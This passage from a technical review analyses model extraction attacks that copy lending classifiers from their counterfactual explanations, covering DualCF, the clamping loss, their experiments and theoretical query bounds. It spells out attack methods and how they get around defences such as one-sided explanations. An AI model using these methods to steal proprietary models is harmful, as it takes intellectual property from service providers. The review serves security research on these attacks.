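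In separate batches, each push takes effect in full. With a step size of 0.1, the surrogate approves every income after the first batch and refuses every income after the second. Training may eventually settle, but until then the surrogate's boundary depends heavily on which example came last.

Close pairs are also harder to fit than distant ones. The gap between 9.9 and 10.1 is about a fortieth of the gap between 2 and 10.1, so the surrogate needs a weight about forty times as large to separate the closer pair with the same confidence. Training therefore takes longer, and a penalty on large weights, which many programs apply by default, hinders the attack.

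### Overconfident target models

A service might try to keep its counterfactuals away from the decision boundary by requiring the model to give the new decision a probability of, say, 90%. Wang and colleagues observe that this has little effect when the target is an overconfident neural network, because its probabilities jump from near 0 to near 1 within a narrow strip around the boundary.

Suppose the lender uses logistic regression with s = k·(x − 10), where x is income and k sets how steeply the probability of approval rises. The probability reaches 90% when s is about 2.2, at an income of 10 + 2.2/k. The counterfactual is therefore at 12.2 when k is 1 and at 10.1 when k is 22. Requiring 99% moves the steeper model's counterfactual only to 10.21.

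Long training can produce this steepness. Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear boundary separates the training data, the weights grow without limit, although ever more slowly. Their theorem covers linear models, and real lending data are rarely linearly separable, but a large network can often fit its training data perfectly and may then behave similarly.

A high confidence threshold does not necessarily stop DualCF, even when k is 1. If the service requires 90% confidence for refusals as well as approvals, the second counterfactual is at 7.8, and the midpoint of 7.8 and 12.2 is still 10. The 2020 attack would place its threshold at 7.1, midway between 2 and 12.2.

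### Why one pair is enough for a linear model

Wang and colleagues prove that a single pair determines a linear target model if its two points lie directly opposite each other and equally far from the boundary. Let the model approve when w·x ≥ t, where w is the list of weights and w·x the weighted sum of the features. Let x0 be a point on the boundary, so that w·x0 = t. The assumption is that

c = x0 + a·w and c′ = x0 − a·w

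for the same positive number a. The vector w is at right angles to the boundary, so this is what a service that minimises Euclidean distance would return if it overshot the boundary equally in both directions. The proof takes three steps.

1. Subtracting the points gives c − c′ = 2a·w. This is the weight vector up to a positive factor, so it gives the direction of the boundary.
2. Averaging the points gives (c + c′)/2 = x0, which lies on the boundary.
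3. There is only one flat boundary with that direction through that point. A surrogate that approves when (c − c′)·x ≥ (c − c′)·x0 is therefore functionally equivalent to the target, since dividing both sides by 2a gives w·x ≥ t.

If the initial query gets an approval instead of a refusal, c and c′ change places, and the labels reveal which is which.

For the lender with two criteria, suppose the service overshoots to a score of 10.5 for an approval or 9.5 for a refusal. Querying (1, 1) returns c = (1.42, 1.56), and querying c returns c′ = (1.30, 1.40). Their difference is (0.12, 0.16), which has the correct ratio of 3 to 4, and their midpoint is (1.36, 1.48), which scores exactly 10. This gives the rule 0.12·x1 + 0.16·x2 ≥ 0.4, which is the lender's own rule divided by 25.

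An attacker who trains a surrogate on this pair, instead of doing the algebra, may get a different line. Soudry and colleagues point out that training does not lead to the usual widest-margin boundary if the program treats the intercept as one more weight, as is common. For this pair, training then leads towards a line that weighs savings about 3.5 times as heavily as income, when the true ratio is 1.33. Shifting the features so that the pair's midpoint is zero removes the error.

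### When the assumption fails

If c and c′ lie on opposite sides of the boundary, at distances p and q from it, their midpoint misses the boundary by half the difference between p and q. Suppose the service requires 90% confidence for an approval but accepts a refusal at any confidence. With k equal to 1, the one-feature lender would then return 12.2 and a point just below 10, and the midpoint would be about 11.1.

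The opposite problem arises when the first counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary. The nearest refusal is then practically the same point, so the pair gives no usable direction. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that DualCF assumes counterfactuals off the boundary and provides no bound on the number of queries. They later showed that one exact counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear model under suitable distance measures, so the second query is mainly useful when the service overshoots the boundary by an unknown amount.

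Rounding distorts the direction more than the location. If the lender rounds its suggestions to the nearest £1,000, the pair becomes (1.4, 1.6) and (1.3, 1.4), and the difference suggests that savings count twice as much as income. The midpoint scores 10.05, which is still close to the true threshold.

The distance measure also affects how many pairs the attacker needs. Under Manhattan distance, the lender's counterfactuals change only savings, so the query (1, 1) gives the pair (1, 1.875) and (1, 1.625). Their midpoint is on the boundary, but a surrogate trained on this pair alone may ignore income and approve anyone with savings of at least £17,500. Such a surrogate would agree with the lender on about 78% of the square. A second query, (3, 0), gives the pair (3, 0.375) and (3, 0.125), and the line through the two midpoints is the lender's boundary. In general, a linear model with d features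 may need d pairs when each counterfactual changes only one feature.

For yes-or-no features, the second query can be useless. If opening a savings account is the only change that turns a refusal into an approval, the nearest refusal to the resulting counterfactual may be the original applicant, in which case the second query returns an example the attacker already had.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested DualCF on two synthetic and three real datasets, with 100 runs for each query budget. The 2020 attack was among the baselines. DualCF had higher fidelity when the attacker made few queries, but its lead narrowed as the number of queries grew. They published the results as curves rather than tables.

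The gap between DualCF and the 2020 attack should narrow somewhat as the number of queries grows. DualCF gets an approved and a refused example close to the boundary from the first query onwards. The 2020 attack also collects counterfactuals on both sides, and once it has enough of them, most parts of the boundary have an example of each kind nearby.

They also varied the models' capacity, the probability threshold for counterfactuals, the distance measure, the class balance of the queries, and whether the pairs were kept together or shuffled. Most of these correspond to the conditions above. For a linear target, a higher threshold should do little harm to the attack if it applies equally to both decisions, and unbalanced queries still produce balanced training data. Shuffling and a distance measure that favours changing a single feature should both slow the attack. The paper swaps the names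 of the formulas for Manhattan and Euclidean distance, which makes its results on distance harder to interpret.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) tested DualCF against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, and the surrogates were also forests. After 3,000 queries, DualCF was no better than the 2020 attack. With counterfactuals from DiCE, the program used in the 2020 experiments, DualCF's fidelity on test data was 98% to 99%, while the 2020 attack's was 100% after rounding. With closest counterfactuals, both reached 100%.

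This comparison is weak evidence about small query budgets, because both attacks had already copied the target model almost completely. The data were also unfavourable to DualCF. This version of COMPAS has three yes-or-no features and two that take a limited set of ordered values, so many second queries may have added little information.

Khouna and colleagues also found that DiCE's counterfactuals often led to better surrogates than the closest ones did, for both attacks. They suggest this is because DiCE's counterfactuals are more varied and don't all lie next to the boundary. This finding sits uneasily with the argument for DualCF, which depends on points close to the boundary. But in a tree or forest, the closest counterfactual often changes only a feature or two, so a close pair reveals one threshold and little about the rest of the model.

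### The cost of the second query

DualCF makes two counterfactual queries for each of its N initial inputs. The horizontal axis of the plots shows the "size of queries", which appears to mean N, so the reported numbers appear to include only the first query for each input. Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) explain in *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* that the 2020 attack obtains M training examples from M/2 queries, while DualCF also has to send the M/2 counterfactuals back.

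For 100 initial inputs, the costs are as follows.

| Attack | Queries to the service | Training examples | Examples per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2020 attack | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| DualCF | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| DualCFX | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |

DualCF therefore gets no more examples per query than an attacker who receives only labels, so any advantage must come from where those examples lie. If the plots leave out the second query, a DualCF result at 100 queries should be compared with the 2020 attack at 200. The correction probably matters most when queries are few, because fidelity tends to rise fastest there and DualCF had its largest lead there. In the 2020 experiments with real records, going from 500 to 1,000 queries raised fidelity by up to about two percentage points, so a small lead could come entirely from the uncounted queries.

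Dissanayake and Dutta tested both DualCFX and a baseline modelled on the 2020 attack with either 100 or 200 initial queries. Comparing DualCFX at 100 with the baseline at 200 is fairer, because both attackers then make 200 calls to the service. DualCFX has the higher fidelity in six of these eight comparisons. The two exceptions involve HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, when the attacker did not know the target's architecture. In those two cases, DualCFX reached 91% on test data and the baseline 95%, and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole space the figures were 92% and 93%.

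Most of these results support the idea behind DualCF, even counting every query. But they are for the variant that keeps the original query, so they don't show how plain DualCF would have performed.

### Dependence on two-sided counterfactuals

The second query always starts on the opposite side of the boundary from the first. If the first applicant was refused, the attacker needs the lender to explain how an approved applicant could lose the loan. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to explain favourable decisions too, but a service designed to help people obtain a loan has little reason to do so. Dissanayake and Dutta identify this dependence as a limitation of DualCF, and Wang and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that giving counterfactuals in only one direction could serve as a defence.

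The defence blocks the second counterfactual, but an attacker can still find a nearby refusal. After receiving 10.1, the attacker can step back towards the original query and ask for labels alone. Queries at 10.05 and 10 are approved, and one at 9.9 is refused. The attacker now has the same pair as before, after four queries instead of two. An attacker who skips these steps has only refusals far from the boundary and approvals close to it, so boundary shift always pulls the surrogate's threshold down, and the surrogate approves too many applicants.

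## 2024: attacks when only rejected applicants get counterfactuals

In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta designed an attack for services that give counterfactuals only to rejected applicants. They expect such services to be more common, because approved applicants seldom need a counterfactual. Wang and colleagues also say it is uncommon to explain how a good decision could turn bad, although they think such explanations could warn people what to avoid.

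In this setting, an attacker can still learn the decision on any input, but DualCF no longer works because its second query returns an approval without a counterfactual.

Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applicants might pool information to estimate their chances before applying, since applying for a credit card can lower a credit score. If they pooled explanations of their refusals, they would have only one-sided counterfactuals, like model thieves in this setting.

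### Errors in one direction

In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues trained surrogates on equal numbers of approvals and refusals. One-sided counterfactuals remove this balance. An attacker who sends 100 queries always gets 100 approvals, because each query is either approved or returns an approved counterfactual. The only refusals are the queries the lender refused. If it refused 20, the surrogate trains on five approvals for every refusal.

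Boundary shift also gets worse. In the previous section's one-feature example, the true threshold is 10, but ordinary training on the refusal at 2 and its counterfactual at 10.1 put the surrogate's threshold at 6.05. Querying an approved applicant at 15 no longer corrects this, because the query returns only a label and 10.1 is already the nearest approval.

Querying more rejected applicants improves the attacker's estimate of the threshold. If applicants at 2, 5 and 8 all receive the counterfactual 10.1, the estimate rises to 9.05, midway between 8 and 10.1. This is still too low, and with many features the attacker needs rejected applicants close to every part of the boundary.

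### The clamping loss

Dissanayake and Dutta's Counterfactual Clamping Attack uses the same queries and changes only how the surrogate learns from the answers.

1. The attacker submits each input and records the decision as 1 for an approval or 0 for a refusal.
2. For each refusal, they also record the counterfactual and give it a label of its own, 0.5.
3. They train the surrogate with a loss function that treats the three labels differently.

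Let p be the surrogate's probability of approval for some input. For ordinary queries the loss is the usual one, −ln p for an approval and −ln(1 − p) for a refusal. For a counterfactual it is

−k·ln p − (1 − k)·ln(1 − p) − h(k) if p is at most k, and 0 if p is above k

where h(k) = −k·ln k − (1 − k)·ln(1 − k), a constant that makes the loss zero at p = k. The attacker usually sets k to 0.5. Setting k to 1 turns the formula back into −ln p, so the 2020 attack is a special case.

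The next table compares three ways of scoring a counterfactual. The middle column shows an alternative that Dissanayake and Dutta also tested, which requires the surrogate to give the counterfactual a probability of exactly 0.5. Its values here have a constant 0.69 subtracted so that the minimum is zero.

| Surrogate's probability p | Ordinary approval | Exactly 0.5 | Clamping, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
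| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0 |

Raising the surrogate's p always lowers the ordinary loss, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from the counterfactual. Clamping stops this once the counterfactual is on the boundary.

In the one-feature example, suppose the attacker has only the refusal at 2 and its counterfactual at 10.1. The refusal pushes the surrogate's threshold up. The counterfactual pushes it back down only when the threshold passes 10.1 and the counterfactual's probability drops below 0.5. The threshold therefore settles close to 10.1, compared with 6.05 under ordinary training.

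However, clamping limits the threshold in only one direction. If the attacker also has an approval at 15, training tends towards the midpoint of 2 and 15, which is 8.5. The counterfactual at 10.1 is already on the approved side, so it has no effect. The threshold is still 1.5 too low, but the error is smaller than before. If the approval were at 20, the midpoint would be 11, and the counterfactual would keep the threshold at about 10.1.

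In practice, surrogates seem to place their boundaries near the counterfactuals. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, the clamped surrogates' probabilities for approved points formed two clusters, one just above 0.5 and one near 1. Dissanayake and Dutta attribute the cluster near 0.5 to counterfactuals and the one near 1 to ordinary approvals. Surrogates trained the ordinary way gave probabilities above 0.5 to more of the applicants the target rejected than the clamped ones did, which is consistent with boundary shift.

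Requiring exactly 0.5 would correct the error in the example with an approval at 15 by raising the threshold from 8.5 to 10.1. But it makes the surrogate worse when the service overshoots. If the counterfactual were 12, this loss would put the threshold at about 12, so the surrogate would refuse everyone between 10 and 12, while clamping would leave the threshold at 8.5. In tests on 20 targets, the exact version did worse than clamping. Dissanayake and Dutta also explain that it penalises counterfactuals well inside the approved region, which moves the surrogate's boundary too far in that direction.

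### Results with 400 queries

The main experiment used four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Default Credit and HELOC. The targets were neural networks with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. A program generated the counterfactuals by searching for the one closest to each input in Euclidean distance. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, each with a newly trained target. The comparison attack is the 2020 method restricted to one-sided counterfactuals. The two attacks differ only in k, so differences in their results measure the effect of the loss function.

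Dissanayake and Dutta also balanced the classes in Adult and Default Credit by removing some of the larger class. This makes high fidelity more meaningful, because a surrogate that always gives the same answer would have a fidelity near 50% on test data, compared with about 81% on the unbalanced Adult data used in 2020.

The table shows fidelity when the surrogate has the same architecture as the target. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second for clamping.

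| Dataset | Test data | Inputs drawn evenly from the whole space |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% → 94% | 84% → 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% → 96% | 94% → 96% |
| Default Credit | 89% → 99% | 95% → 96% |
| HELOC | 91% → 96% | 92% → 94% |

On test data, clamping reduces the surrogate's disagreement with the target by a third on Adult, half on COMPAS and about nine tenths on Default Credit. On Default Credit, the reported spread between runs also falls from 8.9 percentage points to 0.9. Fidelity on evenly drawn inputs barely changes for this dataset, so ordinary training had probably misplaced the boundary in a small part of the input space that contains many real customers.

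When the surrogate had an extra hidden layer of 5 neurons, clamping produced similar gains on test data, between 3 and 7 points. On evenly drawn inputs, it still gained 6 points on Adult and 2 on HELOC, but nothing on COMPAS or Default Credit. Its results on those two datasets varied much more between runs, with a spread of 8.9 points on COMPAS and 11.8 on Default Credit, compared with about 2 for ordinary training. Some of the clamped surrogates must have been poor copies outside the region where real people's data lie.

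### Fewer queries and larger surrogates

Dissanayake and Dutta also tried every combination of three target and three surrogate architectures on Adult, COMPAS and HELOC, with 100 and 200 queries. Of the 54 resulting comparisons on test data, clamping had higher fidelity in 47, tied in six, and was one point lower in one.

On evenly drawn inputs, clamping raised fidelity in 31 of the 54 comparisons, made no difference in 11 and lowered it in 12. It raised fidelity in all 18 comparisons on Adult, where the largest gain was from 75% to 87%, with 200 queries. All the drops were on COMPAS and HELOC, and 11 of the 12 involved surrogates with three or four hidden layers. The largest drop was from 94% to 85%, on COMPAS with 100 queries. Clamping therefore carries little risk for an attacker who wants to predict decisions about real applicants, but one who wants a copy that is accurate everywhere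 might do better with a small surrogate.

These losses are consistent with the criticism by Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, that clamping risks overfitting when queries are few. Their method builds a prototype of each class instead of training a neural network. Each prototype is a small set of representative points that averages the class's ordinary queries with the counterfactuals, and a penalty keeps the two prototypes equally far from the counterfactuals. The surrogate gives a new input the class of the nearer prototype.

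Zhao and colleagues report higher fidelity than clamping on all four datasets, for example 93% against 90% on Adult with 300 queries. But their figures for the earlier attacks don't look like independent measurements. Those for ordinary training with 500 queries match Dissanayake and Dutta's for 400, including the spreads, even though the targets were logistic regressions instead of neural networks. Each time the query budget drops by 100, fidelity falls by exactly 2 points and the spread grows by exactly 0.3, for both earlier attacks on all four datasets. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the table is weak evidence that prototypes work better.

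### How the type of counterfactual matters

A lender may prefer counterfactuals that are more useful to applicants than the closest one. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six types on HELOC:

- **Closest** counterfactuals minimise Euclidean distance.
- **Sparse** counterfactuals minimise Manhattan distance, which tends to change few features.
- **Actionable** counterfactuals come from DiCE, with four features held fixed because the applicant supposedly can't change them.
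- **Nearest-neighbour** counterfactuals are records of real people on the approved side.
- **Robust** counterfactuals, from a method called ROAR, should still lead to approval if the lender later changes its model somewhat.
- **Autoencoder-based** counterfactuals come from C-CHVAE, a method that uses a neural network trained to generate realistic records.

The table again shows fidelity with ordinary training first and clamping second.

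| Type | Test data, 100 queries | Test data, 200 | Evenly drawn inputs, 100 | Evenly drawn inputs, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 91% → 95% | 93% → 96% | 91% → 93% | 93% → 95% |
| Sparse | 93% → 95% | 94% → 96% | 89% → 92% | 91% → 95% |
| Actionable (DiCE) | 93% → 94% | 95% → 95% | 90% → 91% | 93% → 94% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93% → 95% | 94% → 96% | 93% → 93% | 94% → 95% |
| Robust (ROAR) | 91% → 92% | 93% → 95% | 87% → 85% | 92% → 92% |
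| Autoencoder (C-CHVAE) | 77% → 80% | 78% → 82% | 90% → 89% | 85% → 78% |

On test data, clamping helps most with the closest counterfactuals, where it gains 4 points at 100 queries. With the actionable ones it gains 1 point or nothing. Dissanayake and Dutta checked the target model's probabilities for the counterfactuals and found that every type except the closest often lay well inside the approved region.

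Clamping works less well with such counterfactuals because it assumes they are near the boundary. Suppose the one-feature lender gives the applicant at 2 a counterfactual of 14 instead of 10.1. If the attacker has no other data, clamping puts the threshold near 14, about 4 too high. Ordinary training puts it midway, at 8, which is 2 too low. For an applicant at 6 with the same counterfactual, the midpoint is 10, the true threshold. A distant counterfactual can thus cancel some of the boundary shift, which may be why ordinary training did slightly better on test data with sparse, actionable and nearest-neighbour counterfactuals than with the closest ones. It may also help explain why Khouna and colleagues got better copies of trees from DiCE than from closest counterfactuals.

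Approved queries limit the clamped surrogate's error. For example, an approval at 11 rules out a threshold of 14. This is probably why clamping still reaches 92% to 96% on test data with five of the six types.

C-CHVAE is the exception. Fidelity on test data stays near 80% with or without clamping. On evenly drawn inputs, as queries increase, it falls from 90% to 85% with ordinary training and from 89% to 78% with clamping. The extra counterfactuals apparently cause this drop, and clamping makes it worse by treating them as boundary points.

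Distance from the boundary explains why clamping can do harm here, but probably not why C-CHVAE does so badly overall, since nearest-neighbour and robust counterfactuals also tend to lie far from the boundary. Zhao and colleagues report a similar weakness on Adult, where C-CHVAE gave 77% to 83% fidelity and every other type gave at least 89%. They attribute this to generative models generally performing poorly on tabular data. Oksuz and colleagues recommend a comparison with an attacker who has the same queries but no explanations. Neither study includes one, so it's unclear whether C-CHVAE's counterfactuals help an attacker at all.

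### Comparison with DualCFX

Dissanayake and Dutta also compared clamping with DualCFX, the version of DualCF that keeps the original queries. They tested clamping both with one-sided counterfactuals and with all the data DualCFX collects. The next table shows fidelity for 200 initial queries when the attacker knows the target's architecture.

| Dataset and reference set | 2020 attack, two-sided | DualCFX | Clamping, one-sided | Clamping, DualCFX's data |
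|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Credit, test data | 96% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Default Credit, evenly drawn | 90% | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| HELOC, test data | 96% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| HELOC, evenly drawn | 93% | 98% | 89% | 99% |

With the same data, clamping beat DualCFX in 10 of 16 comparisons, by up to 5 points, and tied in the other 6. The comparisons also included tests with 100 queries and with an unknown architecture. The loss function is therefore useful even when a service explains both approvals and rejections.

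On Default Credit, one-sided clamping came close to DualCFX and usually beat the two-sided version of the 2020 attack. On HELOC, it did worse than the 2020 attack in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 7 points.

Part of this deficit comes from having fewer counterfactuals. If the lender refuses half the queries, 200 queries give the one-sided attacker 100 counterfactuals, the 2020 attacker 200 and the DualCFX attacker 400. When both have 100 counterfactuals, one-sided clamping (200 queries) trails the 2020 attack (100 queries) by up to 2 points in three of the four HELOC cases and ties in the other. On Default Credit, it leads in all four cases by 3 to 6 points.

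The HELOC deficit may be partly due to chance. In the tests of different architectures, one-sided clamping with 200 queries reached 95% on both test data and evenly drawn inputs, compared with 92% and 89% here. That result apparently came from the same kinds of network. Dissanayake and Dutta warn that exact figures vary with the data split, the initial weights and the counterfactual program. A difference of a few points between attacks on a single dataset may not be reliable.

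### Smoother targets are easier to copy

Dissanayake and Dutta also tested whether it matters how abruptly the target's output changes. They measured this by the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance in the input. They varied the constant by training targets with different penalties on large weights, and kept the surrogate's settings fixed. They estimated each target's constant by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplying these factors together.

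Targets with smaller constants, which are smoother, were easier to copy with the same number of queries. Dissanayake and Dutta's theory suggests that this is because each counterfactual constrains the surrogate over a larger region. If the surrogate and the target give the same probability at a counterfactual and both change slowly, they must also give similar probabilities nearby.

But steepness alone doesn't change decisions. A logistic regression with s = k·(x − 10) has its threshold at 10 whether k is 1 or 22, and a surrogate needs only the threshold to reproduce the decisions. A stronger penalty on large weights also tends to give a neural network a simpler boundary, which is easier to copy whatever its steepness. The experiment changed steepness and boundary complexity together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Either way, lenders face a trade-off, because developers commonly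 use the same penalty to make models more accurate on new applicants.

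## How many counterfactuals a given fidelity requires

The clamping loss came from a theoretical analysis of how a copy's error shrinks as the number of counterfactuals grows. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta derived bounds for three cases: convex approval regions, neural networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, and models whose output changes slowly. The first two bounds assume the service returns the closest counterfactual under Euclidean distance.

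### A right angle at the boundary

The line from a query to its closest counterfactual meets a smooth decision boundary at a right angle. A ball centered on the query, with the counterfactual on its surface, has no part of the boundary inside it, because any boundary point there would be closer to the query than the counterfactual is. The boundary therefore touches the ball at the counterfactual without crossing it, so the two surfaces have the same tangent plane there. The line from the query is a radius of the ball, so it is perpendicular to that plane.

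Each answer thus gives the attacker a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there. If x is the query and c its counterfactual, the tangent plane consists of all points z for which

(c − x)·z = (c − x)·c

For the lender who approves when 3·x1 + 4·x2 is at least 10, the query (1, 1) returns the counterfactual (1.36, 1.48). The formula then gives 0.36·z1 + 0.48·z2 = 1.2, which is the lender's boundary equation multiplied by 0.12. One exact counterfactual is enough to recover the whole boundary because a flat boundary is the same as its tangent plane.

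A curved boundary requires more counterfactuals than a straight one. Suppose another lender, using the same units of £10,000, approves applicants when income times savings, x1·x2, is at least 4. The query (1, 1) returns (2, 2), where the tangent to the boundary is x1 + x2 = 4. The query (3.75, 0) returns (4, 1), where the tangent is x1 + 4·x2 = 8, and (0, 3.75) returns (1, 4), where it is 4·x1 + x2 = 8.

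### Enclosing a convex approval region

This lender's approval region is convex, which means that a straight line between two approved points never leaves it. A tangent plane can't cut through a convex region, so the attacker knows that the lender refuses every point beyond the plane. The surrogate approves the points that lie on the same side of every tangent plane as the approval region. These points form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, which encloses the true approval region.

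Such a surrogate never refuses anyone the lender would approve. All its errors lie in the gaps between the planes and the curved boundary. With the three tangents above, it approves an applicant at (2.67, 1.33), whom the lender refuses because the product is only 3.56. The next table shows how much of the square from 0 to 4 the surrogate gets wrong when the counterfactuals are evenly spread along the curve.

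| Counterfactuals | Share of the square with the wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.34% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

Three counterfactuals leave two gaps, five leave four and nine leave eight. Each time the number of gaps doubles, the error falls to about a quarter of its previous value.

An attacker who doesn't know the boundary can't space the counterfactuals so neatly. Dissanayake and Dutta assume random queries instead, which lead to random points on the boundary. Böröczky and Reitzner (2004), in *Approximation of smooth convex bodies by random circumscribed polytopes*, had already worked out the geometry. They chose n independent random points on the surface of a smooth convex body, took the polytope enclosed by the tangent planes at those points, and calculated its expected volume. With d features, the polytope's expected excess volume is

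τ·n^(−2/(d−1))

plus terms that become negligible as n grows. The factor τ does not depend on n.

If all features range from 0 to 1 and the reference inputs are distributed uniformly over the unit cube, the probability that the surrogate and target disagree equals the excess volume. Expected fidelity is therefore 1 − ε, where ε is of order n^(−2/(d−1)).

### Why extra features slow the attack

*From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025), a survey of this kind of approximation, traces the exponent to two facts. First, the gap between a smooth surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact, so a patch half as wide has a gap a quarter as deep. Second, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the n planes must together cover it.

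With 11 features, the boundary has ten dimensions. Halving the width of every patch in all ten directions takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many planes and reduces the error to a quarter. Halving the error takes the square root of that factor, or 32 times as many planes. In general, with d features, the attacker needs 2^((d−1)/2) times as many counterfactuals to halve the error.

| Features | To halve the error | To cut the error to a tenth |
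|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times as many | 10 times |
| 11 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 21 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Placing the queries more cleverly would not change these factors. Hoehner reports that the best polytopes have the same exponent as random ones, and that no polytope does better for a ball. The best polytopes have more faces where the boundary curves more, which lowers only the constant.

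Dissanayake and Dutta prove an order-of-magnitude relationship between fidelity and the number of queries, although they call it an "exact relationship". With 11 features (d) and 100 counterfactuals (n), n^(−2/(d−1)) is 0.40. The error is then about 2% if τ is 0.05 and about 20% if τ is 0.5, and an attacker who hasn't seen the boundary doesn't know τ. The theorem therefore describes how quickly the error shrinks once n is large, but an attacker can't use it to calculate how many counterfactuals bring fidelity to, say, 95%.

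The n in the proof also counts only queries that the target refuses. If the lender refuses a quarter of the cube and gives one-sided counterfactuals, an attacker who draws queries uniformly from the cube has to send about 4n queries.

### When the assumptions fail

Few models have a convex approval region, though Dissanayake and Dutta name one kind of neural network whose design guarantees it. If the refusal region is convex instead, the tangent planes enclose that region and the surrogate refuses too many people. The attacker also has to place queries more densely to get the same spacing between counterfactuals. Suppose the lender refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1. Queries at a distance of 0.5 from the centre have to be 0.05 apart for their counterfactuals to be 0.1 apart. If the lender approved everyone inside the circle, queries at a distance of 2 from the centre could be 0.2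 apart for the same result. If the boundary bends both ways, a tangent plane may cut through both regions, and the polytope argument no longer works.

Corners in the decision boundary also cause errors. Suppose a model has ten features between 0 and 1 and approves only applicants with at least 0.5 on each. For an applicant with ten zeros, the closest counterfactual is the corner (0.5, …, 0.5). The tangent formula then produces the rule "the features must total at least 5", which would wrongly approve someone with five ones and five zeros. Only applicants who fail exactly one criterion receive a counterfactual on a flat face of the boundary, and they occupy about 1% of the feature space.

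The right angle also depends on Euclidean distance. Under Manhattan distance, the lender with the linear rule answers (1, 1) with (1, 1.75), and the formula yields a surrogate that uses only savings. Even a service that uses Euclidean distance will rescale features first. The attacker has to know the service's scale, because the angle is right only on that scale. In 2026, Otto and colleagues worked out what counterfactuals reveal about linear models under other distance measures.

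The theorem measures fidelity on inputs spread evenly over the cube. Real applicants cluster, so many of them or hardly any may fall in the gaps between the planes and the boundary.

### Networks with flat pieces

The second bound covers ReLU networks, like those Milli and colleagues studied, and doesn't require convexity. Each unit in these networks outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. One closest counterfactual on a flat piece determines the plane containing that piece.

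Dissanayake and Dutta divide the cube into a grid of small cells and assume that the boundary is flat inside each cell it crosses. The attacker succeeds if every cell the boundary crosses contains at least one counterfactual. They derive the probability of success in three steps.

1. For each cell, consider all the queries whose closest counterfactual lands in it. Let v be the volume of this set for the cell that is hardest to reach.
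2. A random query misses a given cell with probability at most 1 − v, so n queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − v)^n.
3. If the boundary crosses k cells, the probability that at least one of them gets no counterfactual is at most k·(1 − v)^n.

The attacker therefore succeeds with probability

P ≥ 1 − k·(1 − v)^n

The published proof adds up the cells' probabilities of being missed as if no two cells could be missed at once. Several can be, but the sum is still an upper limit on the probability of failure, so the bound holds.

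With k = 100 and v = 0.01, 757 queries give a 95% chance of success. This is the best case for 100 cells. The sets of queries that lead to different cells don't overlap, so v can't be larger than 1/k, and it equals 1/k only when all cells are equally easy to reach. If the hardest cell had v = 0.0001, the same guarantee would take about 76,000 queries.

The flatness assumption fails in cells that contain a crease, so Dissanayake and Dutta also assume that the grid is fine enough to make these cells a negligible share. But a finer grid has more cells, and each is harder to reach. With 11 features and cells 0.1 wide, a boundary with an area of 1 crosses at least 7 billion cells, and the formula then requires more than 180 billion queries.

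A single plane across the middle of the cube has area 1, and one counterfactual reveals it completely. The bound is so loose here because it requires a separate counterfactual in every cell, even when thousands of cells contain parts of the same plane. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they can't characterise k and v precisely for a given network.

Work on measuring physical objects suggests that the number of flat pieces is a better guide. In *An Efficient Proximity Probing Algorithm for Metrology*, Panahi, Adler and colleagues studied a probe that returns only the distance from a chosen point to an object's boundary. In the journal version, Goldberg and his co-authors (2015) give an algorithm that determines a convex polygon exactly with at most 3.5 probes per corner plus five, or 26 for a hexagon. A closest counterfactual reveals both this distance and the direction, so it is at least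 as informative as the probe. The result is limited to two dimensions, but it shows that the error for a flat-sided region can reach zero after a fixed number of answers, instead of shrinking at the slow rate for curved regions.

### One-sided and two-sided counterfactuals

For a linear model, one counterfactual settles everything, so the only question is whether the attacker gets one. With two-sided counterfactuals, the first query is enough. With one-sided counterfactuals, the attacker needs at least one refusal, and n random queries produce one with probability

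1 − (1 − v)^n

where v is now the volume of the refusal region. The lender with the linear rule refuses 26% of the square from 0 to 4, so ten random queries have a 95% chance of success. If the lender refused only 5%, it would take 59.

This disadvantage comes mostly from assuming that queries are random. An attacker who wants a refusal from a lender can submit an application for someone with no income or savings.

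The difference is more serious for networks. Two-sided counterfactuals let the attacker reach each flat piece from both sides, so more queries lead to it. If the lender refuses half the cube and explains only refusals, v can't exceed 0.005 for a boundary that crosses 100 cells, and the 95% guarantee takes at least 1,517 queries instead of 757. A piece that faces only a narrow pocket of refusals is especially hard to reach from the refused side.

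### Counterfactuals that are not the closest

The third bound drops the right-angle assumption and uses only the fact that counterfactuals lie near the boundary. It assumes that the target and surrogate have Lipschitz constants γ and γ′, which limit how fast their outputs change, and that both models give the same output at every counterfactual. The clamping loss is meant to make these outputs match.

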